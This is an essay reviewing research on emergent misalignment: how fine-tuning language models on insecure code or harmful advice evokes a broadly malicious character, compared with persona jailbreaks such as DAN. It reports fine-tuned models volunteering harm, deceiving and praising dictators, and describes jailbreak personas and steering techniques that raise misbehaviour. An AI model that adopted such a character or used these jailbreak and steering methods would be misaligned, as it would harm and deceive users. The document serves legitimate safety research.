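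Careless programmers also write insecure code, but the unbroken run of flaws could explain why the original examples evoked malice, as with the careless adviser. If a careless programmer leaves a hole in nine programs out of ten and a malicious one leaves a hole in every program, 100 flawed programs in a row favor malice by almost 40,000 to one. By that reasoning, a few hundred examples should have been plenty, yet The Decoder reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. The training therefore uses the evidence far less efficiently than an ideal reasoner would.

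Later work has weakened the security-class control. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the same data. It behaved well on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were worded like the training requests, with a class and a legitimate purpose. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar effect from a short mention of a cybersecurity class. Perhaps the stated purpose didn't fully excuse the code, since people with bad intentions also claim to be teaching. Dubiński and colleagues found that the control held up better for GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment, which gave misaligned answers to the reworded questions only 0.3% of the time.

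The most informative control was a "jailbroken" model, which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. If insecure code had merely removed GPT-4o's refusals, the model trained on it should have behaved like the jailbroken one, helping users who asked for something harmful but still giving a bored user sensible suggestions. If the code had evoked a malicious character, the model should have volunteered more harm. Owain Evans, a co-author, reported that the insecure-code model refused malicious requests much more often than the jailbroken one, yet was more misaligned in open conversation, on tests of deception and on TruthfulQA.

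A model can therefore become obliging without volunteering harm, as the obedient identity of 2023 may have done, or start volunteering harm while still refusing many requests. This is good evidence for moderate and strong bundling, and it rules out lost refusals as the whole explanation.

The remaining refusals are also hard for bundling to explain, because a villain should be willing to help with a crime. Perhaps a character who is hostile to the user doesn't want to be useful. A simpler explanation is that the bad character wrote only some of the answers. If it appeared in one conversation out of five, the Assistant would still answer the other four and could refuse.

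### How much of the Assistant remained

Betley and colleagues described the models as inconsistent. The same question could get a harmful answer one time and a decent one the next, and on some questions the models almost always behaved well. The mixture formula allows for this if the bad character has a modest weight. Some questions also give a villain more opportunity to do harm than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, mention harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions.

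Misalignment increased when the models had to answer in the form of code. A villain can name a dictator as a dinner guest equally well in a sentence or in a line of Python, so the code format didn't give the models more opportunity to express bad values. It must have made the bad character more likely to appear.

Dubiński and colleagues found much starker cases when they trained GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the same eight questions, with and without a system prompt instruction to use code-like formatting.

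| Share of insecure code in the training data | Plain questions | Code-like formatting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |

Even a small share of good conversations hid the bad character almost completely, but when the formatting brought it back, a much larger share barely reduced it. Another experiment used models trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it did when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea (8.7% of the time for a user bored on a fishing trip).

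These models had apparently learned both what the bad character was like and when to expect it. The good conversations were evidence about who answers ordinary questions, much as the true trivia answers in the deception study were evidence that the speaker wasn't a general liar. When the bad character did appear, it still behaved in ways that were absent from the training data, as bundling predicts. But a developer who tested such a model only with ordinary questions would see no sign of the bad character.

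The effect also varied between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models twice each, using different random seeds. They measured the difference between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code, to separate the influence of the flaws from that of fine-tuning. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a consistent effect, and three others showed it in only one run. Across these models and GPT-4o, the effect tended to be larger in bigger models (a correlation of 0.67) and was consistent only in those with more than 200 billion parameters.

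Larger models may represent characters more fully, which would let them infer more about a character from a sample of its conduct. But the size threshold is doubtful, because Li and colleagues got substantial evil scores from models of 27 to 32 billion parameters after training them on the same insecure code. The details of training and scoring must therefore matter. The type of data matters too. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, although many of their test sentences concerned safety and harm, which is close to what the advice had taught.

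One of their results is more direct evidence against bundling. After training models on insecure code, they measured both general misalignment and truthfulness on TruthfulQA. At least one became significantly worse in 15 training runs, but both did in only five. If dishonesty and malice belonged to one character, they should have appeared together more often. The tests may have missed small changes in some of the mismatched runs, but the two traits were at most loosely bundled.

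The timing is also hard to reconcile with a simple change of character. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly mastered writing insecure code after eight of 40 training steps but was still well behaved. If the models wrote bad code because they had become bad characters, the change of character should have come first. A rare character may have become more likely from the start while remaining too improbable to show up in the tests, but then something narrower must have been producing the insecure code at first.

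This gap closed when the training data consisted of advice, and learning the narrow behavior was hard to separate from becoming broadly misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared early, and they could not avoid it by stopping training once a model had learned at least 90% of the task. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules. On their larger question sets, no schedule that fitted the advice at least as well improved general conduct by more than about two to five points out of 100.

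### Training on a character

If a character causes misalignment to spread, training data that express the character more clearly should make the misalignment spread further. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as one of three characters: an evil assistant, a flatterer, or a confident fabricator. They compared models trained on the evil answers with models trained on plain incorrect advice, using data from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment.

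The evil answers produced much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which produced almost none. The incorrect advice lowered the models' scores on a standard test of knowledge, while the evil answers left the scores nearly unchanged, so a loss of capability doesn't explain the evil models' misalignment. These results are roughly what we'd expect from the example of the careless adviser.

The comparison is not entirely fair, however. The evil answers covered a narrow subject but were openly malicious, so the models only had to extend that malice to other subjects. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also conflicts with other studies, including OpenAI's, in which such advice did cause broad misalignment. Su and colleagues used small models and counted answers as misaligned only if they showed clear intent to harm or control people, or supported illegal or unethical acts, which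 may explain the difference. The evil character also spread to other subjects less strongly than the flatterer and the fabricator did.

They also tested whether prompts that matched a trained character could bring it out. With these prompts, the two original models carried out 0% and 1% of 100 malicious instructions. After training on evil answers, Llama carried out 76% and Qwen 81%. Fine-tuning had made the models far more open to a persona jailbreak, as one would expect if fine-tuning and jailbreaks act on the same character.

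But the prompts for the fabricator succeeded almost as often on models trained to be fabricators, 72% and 81% of the time, though a fabricator has no particular interest in crime. The training may therefore have weakened the models' safety in general. Su and colleagues compared these models with the originals, not with copies trained on good advice. Their test also measured compliance, so it adds little to the evidence on volunteered harm.

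A cleaner experiment used no harmful conduct in its training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the dataset also had 3,000 ordinary examples, and all 90 biographical questions included a distinctive formatting instruction. The fine-tuned model acted as Hitler and became broadly misaligned when given that instruction, but otherwise called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. Berczi and colleagues later put facts of this kind in a prompt.

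When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this dataset themselves, the formatting led it to say its name was Hitler 31% of the time and to give misaligned answers 11% of the time. These rates are modest, but the training data contained no bad behavior that could have spread to other subjects. A general loss of restraint can't explain the result either, since the model behaved normally without the formatting. This is the best evidence from fine-tuning that a model can infer a character from a sample and then act like that character in new ways. As with the prompted version, though, a biography identifies its subject far more clearly than insecure code does.

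### Explanations without a villain

Some researchers think that training on insecure code damages the Assistant without replacing it with any particular character. The post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a GPT-4o trained on the same data that often seemed more human than evil. As ruler of the world, it proposed making kindness mandatory and building centers for empathy. When a user described herself as a Muslim and asked about God, it replied as if it were Muslim too. When GPT-4o judged 100 replies from each model, the fine-tuned model's seemed much more likely to come from a person. The post concludes that the training undid layers of control and returned the model to something closer to its pretrained state.

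One of the original authors replied that the post compared the model with the original GPT-4o and not with the controls. Training on secure code also made models less coherent but didn't make them misaligned, as the post acknowledges. So the loss of coherence may be a side effect of any such training, but the misalignment needs another explanation.

The study by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea of lost restraint more strongly. They trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the highest-rated ones did too, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers don't obviously suggest a villain for a model to imitate. On larger question sets, the fine-tuned models also tended to do worse on the questions where the pretrained model did worse, though the correlation was only about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suspect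 that part of the effect is forgetting, and that personas may describe the change without explaining how it happens.

Forgetting alone can't explain why training on insecure code had so much less effect when a teacher asked for the code, or why the jailbroken model produced harmful content unprompted less often even though it refused fewer harmful requests.

Li and colleagues instead treat emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization, in which bad behavior spreads to questions that resemble the training data. They measured how far each question lay from the training data inside the model before any harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were averaged −0.73. They calculated the correlations from average scores for groups of up to 20 questions, which makes the relationship look stronger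 than it would for single questions, but the relationship appeared in every combination.

Researchers also rewrote datasets from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content. This cut misalignment by about half on average. A bad character should behave equally badly in either format, so the result favors an explanation based on similarity, or at least a character tied closely to the setting in which the model learned it. Adding a few random characters or word fragments to the end of a question could also change the evil score greatly, which would be odd if a stable character were answering.

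Their main argument against an evil persona is the contrast with prompted models. This contrast is less clear for models told to be evil than for models shown eight evil answers. The table gives each model's correlation between distance and evil answers.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
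| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

The average for models told to be evil is near zero mainly because Olmo and Gemma went in opposite directions. In Olmo, the instruction to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models were more consistent, so the contrast between fine-tuning and prompting is real for three of the four models, but it's too uneven to show that the two always have different effects.

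A test question's similarity to the training requests predicts where harm will appear better than it explains what kind of harm it is. The secure-code control used the same user requests as the insecure code, so every test question was equally similar to both sets of requests, yet only the insecure answers caused misalignment. Something about those answers had to generalize, and writing flawed code doesn't by itself lead to praising dictators. A bad character that the model associates mostly with settings like its training data would fit both where the harm appears and what kind it is.

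Fine-tuning may also affect characters other than the Assistant. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models fill in a questionnaire about moral values while playing a range of characters, before and after training on insecure code. After training, the characters became less distinct from one another, and each gave less consistent answers. The Assistant may have moved toward a darker character, or the model may have become worse at playing any character consistently, and the researchers allow that both could happen at once. If the model is worse at keeping its characters distinct, some of its erratic behavior may come from that rather than from a villain who appears in only some conversations.

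## Do prompted and fine-tuned bad characters share the same internal features?

A bad character from a prompt and one from fine-tuning could give the same answers for different reasons, so researchers compare the model's internal states in the two cases. The first such comparisons appeared in 2025, too late to help predict emergent misalignment, but they help show whether an inference from jailbreaks to fine-tuning would have been sound. The two cases overlap a good deal. Training on bad advice strengthens some of the same features that persona jailbreaks activate, and directions found with prompts alone can cause or prevent broad misalignment. Other results suggest that prompted and fine-tuned characters still differ in important ways.

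### How to find a direction and test what it does

An activation direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers in a model's internal state. In Qwen2.5 14B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, there are 5,120 of these numbers at each layer. The simplest way to find a direction $v$ for a trait is the one that Lu and colleagues used for the Assistant Axis, which is to subtract the average internal state without the trait from the average with it. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, doesn't require researchers to choose a trait in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each internal state from a few entries in a very large dictionary:

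$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each entry, or feature, has its own direction $d_i$, and $a_i$ measures how active the feature is. Almost all the $a_i$ are zero at any moment. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

A direction can track a trait without causing it. To test for cause, researchers change the internal state while the model is running. They can add the direction with some strength $\alpha$, which they call steering, or remove whatever part of the state lies along it:

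$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h - \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\, v$$

Suppose the model's internal state were just two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction pointed along the first, (1, 0). Steering with a strength of 2 would give (5, 4), and removing the direction would give (0, 4). If adding a direction makes a normal model misbehave, and removing it makes a misbehaving model behave better, the direction probably helps cause the misbehavior. But any large enough change will disrupt a model, so a good test also includes random directions and a check that the answers still make sense.

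### A feature that persona jailbreaks activate

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o. They trained it on the internal states of the pretrained model, so its features describe what GPT-4o had learned before it became a chatbot. They then fine-tuned copies of the chatbot on insecure code or on obviously wrong advice about one of eight subjects, and gave the original and the copies the same 44 questions. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

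They called the strongest of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen laughing about their raids in a wartime transcript. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, in chatbot conversations it is most active on jailbreaks that ask for an abnormal persona, such as DAN.

To measure the feature's connection with jailbreaks, the researchers compared its activity on prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection with its activity on ordinary requests. They had another model mark which prompts described a rule-breaking persona. The feature was more active on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen ordinary request 96% of the time. When persona jailbreaks were compared with other jailbreaks, such as those that claim to need harmful information for historical research,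 the figure was 93%. This second comparison may have been easier than it sounds, because the other "jailbreaks" may include many ordinary prompts. The researchers describe about 15,000 prompts from the collection as jailbreaks, but Shen and colleagues counted only 1,405 in a full year of data.

None of the 44 test questions was a persona jailbreak, yet the fine-tuned models activated this feature on them more than the original model did. The size of the increase separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one in the main comparison. Steering GPT-4o toward the feature made it answer like a comically evil character. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code and reduced it less in one trained on bad legal information.

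The researchers also tested why training might strengthen the feature. They turned the feature up in the original GPT-4o and measured how this changed the probability of the answers in each dataset. The bad answers became more probable in every set of incorrect advice, while the good answers became less probable in almost every set of correct advice. The mixture formula predicts this result if the feature represents a character who is more likely than the Assistant to give bad advice.

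The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in the tests. This makes it more plausible that a bad character can gain influence before its behavior becomes visible, which was one answer to Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment appears late in training.

More direct evidence came from o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes notes before it answers. Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers without showing it any. Its notes then mentioned characters other than ChatGPT on substantially more prompts than the notes of models rewarded for right answers did. These characters included a "bad boy persona", AntiGPT and DAN. So a model that had learned only that bad answers earned rewards sometimes described itself as DAN, the character from the 2022 jailbreaks.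 A model's notes don't always explain its answers, but the prompts hadn't suggested these names.

The evidence on jailbreaks is still weaker than the evidence on fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues showed that persona jailbreaks activate the feature but not that they depend on it. The feature might activate merely because the model recognizes a toxic character. It also activated on passages that users had flagged as offensive, even though the model had no reason to adopt their writers' voices. Suppressing the feature during a persona jailbreak would test whether the jailbroken character depends on it, but the researchers don't report that experiment.

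No single bad character accounted for all the misbehavior. Most of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, satire or fiction, and one responded to sarcastic descriptions of what not to do. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire feature did reduce its accuracy. The training data also affected which features grew stronger, with obviously wrong advice favoring sarcasm and subtly wrong advice favoring understatement. GPT-4o seems to have been able to represent bad advice in several ways, including as a joke, and each came with its own kind of misconduct. These results fit several smaller bundles of harmful behaviors better than one bundle that contains them all.

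### Directions found with prompts alone

Wang and colleagues started with fine-tuned models and then found the connection with jailbreaks. One could object that they searched 2.1 million features and kept those that produced the result. Chen, Arditi and colleagues worked in the opposite order in *Persona Vectors* (2025), starting with prompted behavior. Their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, which it uses to generate contrasting groups of responses (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The persona vector is the difference between the groups' average internal states. They made vectors for evil, flattery and fabrication, then fine-tuned models and measured how far each had moved along them. These shifts were strongly correlated with changes in the models' behavior, including changes the training data wasn't meant to cause. A direction defined by prompted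 behavior could therefore track the effects of fine-tuning.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested cause as well as correlation, using Qwen2.5 14B. The model first wrote answers under a neutral system prompt. It then read each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in internal state reflected who the model had been told was speaking.

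Nadaf repeated this for four subjects and kept the four main directions for each, which together form a subspace. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. So the model represented a reckless sports adviser much as it represented a reckless programmer. Most of the shared structure also lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

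Nadaf saved the subspace before any fine-tuning. In one experiment, Nadaf removed it from the model's internal state throughout training on bad data. In another, Nadaf added it to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad data.

| Model | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad data | 27.7 |
| Same training, with the persona subspace removed | 0.0 |
| Same training, with a random subspace removed | 27.5 |
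| Not fine-tuned, with the persona subspace added | 45.4 |

The last figure comes from the strongest push that left the answers coherent. Weaker pushes gave rates of 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8%, while a random direction of the same size produced no misalignment. When Nadaf took out the subspace's overlap with the Assistant Axis and repeated the training, the rate of misalignment was still zero. This tested whether removing the subspace had prevented misalignment only by changing how Assistant-like the model was.

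These results show that the structure existed before the bad training, as strong bundling requires, and that prompts describing a speaker were enough to find it. They also complicate the earlier example, in which the careless adviser and the villain were separate characters. Nadaf's prompts described someone reckless and didn't mention malice, yet adding the resulting subspace made the model misbehave broadly. Perhaps Qwen represents dangerous carelessness and malice in similar ways.

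In the removal experiment, the bad behavior didn't spread, but the model also didn't learn to give the bad advice. Its score for the trained behavior fell from 0.902 to zero with the subspace removed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one can stop the spread while leaving the narrow lesson intact. Giving reckless advice may already be part of the bad character, as Nadaf suggests. But the removal may also have left the model unable to imitate any bad speaker, in which case there was no narrow behavior to spread.

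Removing the subspace after training was much less effective, cutting misalignment by 36%. By then the model may have been producing the same behavior in other ways, or removal may work less well on a finished model. Nadaf also describes work by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who found that removal during training reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. When they instead pushed a model away from the persona direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suspect that training compensated for the push.

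In another test, Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code written for a teacher. The insecure version moved the model slightly further toward misaligned answers, but a first step on ordinary chat moved it further than either. After full training, the models trained on code for a teacher were if anything more misaligned, giving misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the insecure version. The original security-class result therefore didn't replicate in this small model, and the first-step difference is weak evidence that training responds to what the code implies about its author.

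### Villains on the web and villains in training data

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same field to separate the effect of the harm from that of the subject matter.

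Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to morality. Among those that did, fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened those for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in all four models, and weakened those for refusals, empathy and the Assistant's identity. The researchers chose about 30 promising features per model and used them to steer the well-behaved copies. The table compares steering with each model's best feature to fine-tuning across the three fields.

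| Model | Strongest feature, as labeled by the researchers | Misaligned answers from steering (%) | Misaligned answers from fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1 | 25.4–35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0 | 16.7–27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6 | 22.9–27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3 | 20.7–26.7 |

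Gemma 3's feature is the closest match to OpenAI's. It responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil version of itself, and strengthening the feature made Gemma describe itself as a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. In the other three models, the strongest feature wasn't about jailbreaks, and only about a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment. Random features from the same group almost never did, so the effect isn't a general result of steering.

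The amount by which training strengthened a feature didn't predict how much misalignment that feature could cause. When Vetter and colleagues turned down the strongest features in the fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma 2 models, this didn't consistently undo the misalignment. A feature can therefore produce bad behavior even if it isn't how fine-tuning produced that behavior.

Restoring the Assistant sometimes worked at least as well as suppressing a bad character. Turning up a feature related to claims about the Assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical version of Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%. This partly supports the explanation that bad behavior appears when a model loses the Assistant's restraint. But Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o with no safety training about as misaligned as it made the normal version. Losing safety training can't explain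 that result, but losing the Assistant character still might, because the version without safety training was also a helpful assistant.

If a model learned its bad characters in pretraining, further training on similar text might bring them back. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated the harmful features, and found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. They picked 50,000 pages for each of three features, filtered them, matched each remaining page with a suitable user question, and trained models on the best 1,000 pairs. When they left the human-written text nearly unchanged, misalignment never exceeded 4.6%, and the models often became incoherent. When they instead trained models on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote based on the same pages, misalignment reached 10.8%, with few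 incoherent answers.

The subject matter explained part of this increase. New answers based on random pages made Gemma 3 misaligned 4.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for answers based on the villainous pages. But human-written text on the same subject matter had little effect.

Wang and colleagues had found something similar when they trained GPT-4o on several human-written datasets. The model became only slightly misaligned, mostly when it had also become somewhat incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was hardly active. When they had GPT-4o lightly reword the answers in four of the datasets before training, misalignment and incoherence both decreased. Human writing can sometimes cause broad misalignment, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment with answers from a chemistry forum. But good answers caused it there too, so the effect may have been different from the one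 caused by training on harmful advice.

The interpretation most favorable to bundling is that a web page about a villain gives a model little evidence about the Assistant. A chat model can learn to reproduce such a page without applying the villain's traits to the Assistant. The generated answers were replies from an assistant, so they were better evidence that the Assistant had changed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the Assistant's role, but they couldn't rule out that models learn more readily from text that sounds like a model. If phrasing matters that much, the training data doesn't work only as evidence about character, since a human villain's writing should reveal as much ill will as an imitation of it.

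### Fine-tuned models don't answer like role-played villains

Costa and Vicente compared prompted and fine-tuned bad characters in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They used GPT-5.4 to generate eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard and a gossip columnist who enjoys humiliating people, and had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B play them. In each role, the models answered a 30-item questionnaire that measures how much someone values care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They also gave the questionnaire, without a role, to copies of these models fine-tuned on insecure code.

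The role-played villains gave care and fairness low scores, even when they gave loyalty, authority or purity the highest possible scores. Unlike any of the eight villains, the fine-tuned models still rated care and fairness highly while their scores for the other values rose, most clearly in the two GPT models.

These results make it unlikely that training on insecure code switches a model to one of these characters. A mixture of villain and Assistant doesn't fit well either. The Assistant values care and fairness most, so the average scores for both should have fallen if a villain answered some of the time. But the training may have evoked a different kind of bad character. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's program might well claim to care about other people, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that deception increased more than any other kind of misalignment in GPT-4o. The eight villains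 were poor tests of this because they openly despised kindness.

Costa and Vicente also used 100 mostly ordinary characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, to test their idea that the training damages a model's ability to play characters in general. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest rating in 19% of its answers before training and in 73% after training on insecure code. The characters' average answers moved further apart, so they didn't all become alike, but they expressed their views with less nuance. A copy trained on secure code also gave extreme ratings 48% of the time, so some of the change came from fine-tuning itself.

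They found a small sign of this inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its internal state as it prepared to play each of 1,000 characters, and calculated how many independent directions it effectively used to distinguish them. If training had moved every character the same distance toward a villain, this number would have stayed the same. In the final layer, it fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only about half a percentage point. The result comes from one training run of each kind, so it is weak evidence for general damage, but it suggests that the model changed in ways a shift toward one character can't explain.

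### When steering and prompting disagree

Much of the evidence for shared features depends on steering, so it matters whether steering a model toward a character resembles prompting it to play that character. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 24 personalities that combined traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, plus a neutral one. They either described each personality in a system prompt or steered the model along directions for its traits, then made roughly 380 harmful requests. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe replies.

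| Model | Personality in the prompt | Personality added by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9 | 3.5 |

When personalities were set by prompts, their order from safest to most dangerous was similar across models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. These rankings didn't carry over to steering. In Gemma and the larger Qwen model, the choice of personality made little difference. In Llama, the ranking partly reversed. Llama gave unsafe replies to 3.8% of requests when prompted to be highly conscientious and agreeable, and to 81.8% when steered toward the same personality.

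Li, Yang and colleagues checked whether steering was simply the stronger method by matching the two methods on how strongly the personality showed in harmless conversations, and the reversal remained. It also appeared when steering was weak enough to cause less harm overall than prompting. They attribute the reversal to Llama's internal direction for conscientiousness pointing partly away from its direction for refusal. Adding conscientiousness therefore removes some refusal, although being conscientious doesn't require refusing less. Their use of compliance as the measure may also matter, since a very agreeable and dutiful assistant could be one that does as it's told.

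Steering and prompting also produced different internal states in Llama. A description in a system prompt and a description with sample conversations produced similar states, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.92. The states produced by steering were much less similar to the prompted ones, at 0.11 to 0.20. Steering with a direction labeled as a trait can therefore change behavior without reproducing the internal state that prompting for that trait produces.

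This weakens one step in the argument from OpenAI's experiment. Turning up the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o misbehave, and persona jailbreaks activate the same feature, but the steered and jailbroken models may reach their bad answers in different ways. The objection is weaker against Nadaf's experiment, in which removing a prompt-derived subspace changed what fine-tuning produced. Li, Yang and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models to be harmful, so their results don't show whether a fine-tuned villain is internally more similar to a prompted one or a steered one.

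## Should the persona jailbreaks have led researchers to expect emergent misalignment?

Before February 2025, the persona jailbreaks gave researchers good reason to test for emergent misalignment, but not enough to expect it. They supported the claim that a model that adopts a character also adopts that character's behavior, which was the least doubtful part of the inference. The rest depended on other experiments, mostly about truthfulness, that were far from conclusive.

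### The argument in steps

Someone making the inference at the time would have had to argue roughly as follows:

1. When a prompt gives a chat model a character, the model behaves as that character would, even in ways the prompt doesn't mention.
2. When a model sees enough examples of some conduct, it infers what kind of character behaves like that and takes on that character.
3. Fine-tuning on examples of conduct affects the model's character in much the same way as putting them in a prompt.
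4. Therefore, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad conduct will take on a bad character and do other kinds of harm that nobody asked for.

Step 1, from character to behavior, had strong support by the end of 2023. Deshpande and colleagues had found that ChatGPT became more abusive when playing people with bad reputations, though the prompts listed none of their faults. Shah and colleagues then got three models to produce harmful text, often in answer to innocent questions. Support was only moderate for harm that the character's description left out, because Shah and colleagues had chosen each character to suit the harm they were looking for.

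The move from behavior to character (step 2) had moderate support, none of it from the jailbreaks. Those prompts named the character, so the model had nothing to infer. Other work had partly filled this gap. Wolf and colleagues had argued in April 2023 that bad text in a prompt shifts a model toward whatever part of it would write such text, and their tests on Llama supported this. Joshi and colleagues found signs of a similar inference in Alpaca. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a question would be truthful, using the model's internal state after it had read the question but before it answered. The classifier's best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 65%, better than chance. They took this to mean that Alpaca had already inferred what kind of author would answer, probably from the question's style or from a false assumption in it.

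Neither experiment tested whether one vice brings out another, though. The classifier also worked better on some topics than on others, and Joshi and colleagues suggest there may be many small groups of truthful authors instead of one large group. If vices are grouped similarly, bad code might evoke a character who is bad only in closely related ways.

The claim that fine-tuning works like a prompt (step 3) had mixed support. Alpaca had become more truthful both after training on true answers and after reading twenty of them in a prompt. Joshi and colleagues proposed that a model trained on true answers learns to replace whatever persona it infers with a truthful one, which then governs its answers on topics outside the training data. This is close to later explanations of emergent misalignment, which involve a malicious persona instead of a truthful one, and they published it sixteen months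 before emergent misalignment was reported. But they presented it as one hypothesis among several and had tested it only for truthfulness.

### Is a bad character easier to learn than a narrow rule?

Even if all three claims are roughly true, a model trained on insecure code could still learn to write insecure code and nothing else. The best reply to this objection is that adopting a bad character may be an easier way to fit the data than learning a narrow rule.

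Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights a little at a time, in the direction that most quickly makes the training answers more probable. It does not search for the most reasonable interpretation of the examples. A model trained on millions of stories, arguments and confessions already represents bad characters. If making such a character more likely also makes insecure code more likely, fine-tuning can use that existing representation. A narrow rule has to include both the bad behavior and a limit on where it applies, and a dataset of only insecure code has no examples that show the limit.

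An invented example shows what this argument does and doesn't establish. Imagine that training can change only two settings in a model. One, *n*, controls how readily the Assistant writes insecure code, and the other, *c*, controls how much weight a bad character has in every conversation. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the first small training step changes each setting in proportion to how much it helps:

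$$\Delta n = \eta\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial n} \qquad\qquad \Delta c = \eta\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial c}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the training answers. Suppose that raising *n* by one unit makes a typical answer ten times as likely, while raising *c* by one unit makes it three times as likely. The slopes of log *p* are log 10 (about 2.3) and log 3 (about 1.1), so the narrow setting moves about twice as far as the other, but the bad character also gains weight. Once the model writes insecure code reliably, raising either setting further barely increases *p*, so training largely stops changing them and the bad character keeps the weight it has gained.

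So the model can learn some of the character even if the narrow lesson is no harder to learn than the broad one. But how much it learns depends on the slopes, which the persona jailbreaks didn't measure. If a bad character hardly changes the probability of insecure code, the second slope is close to zero and the argument predicts almost no spread.

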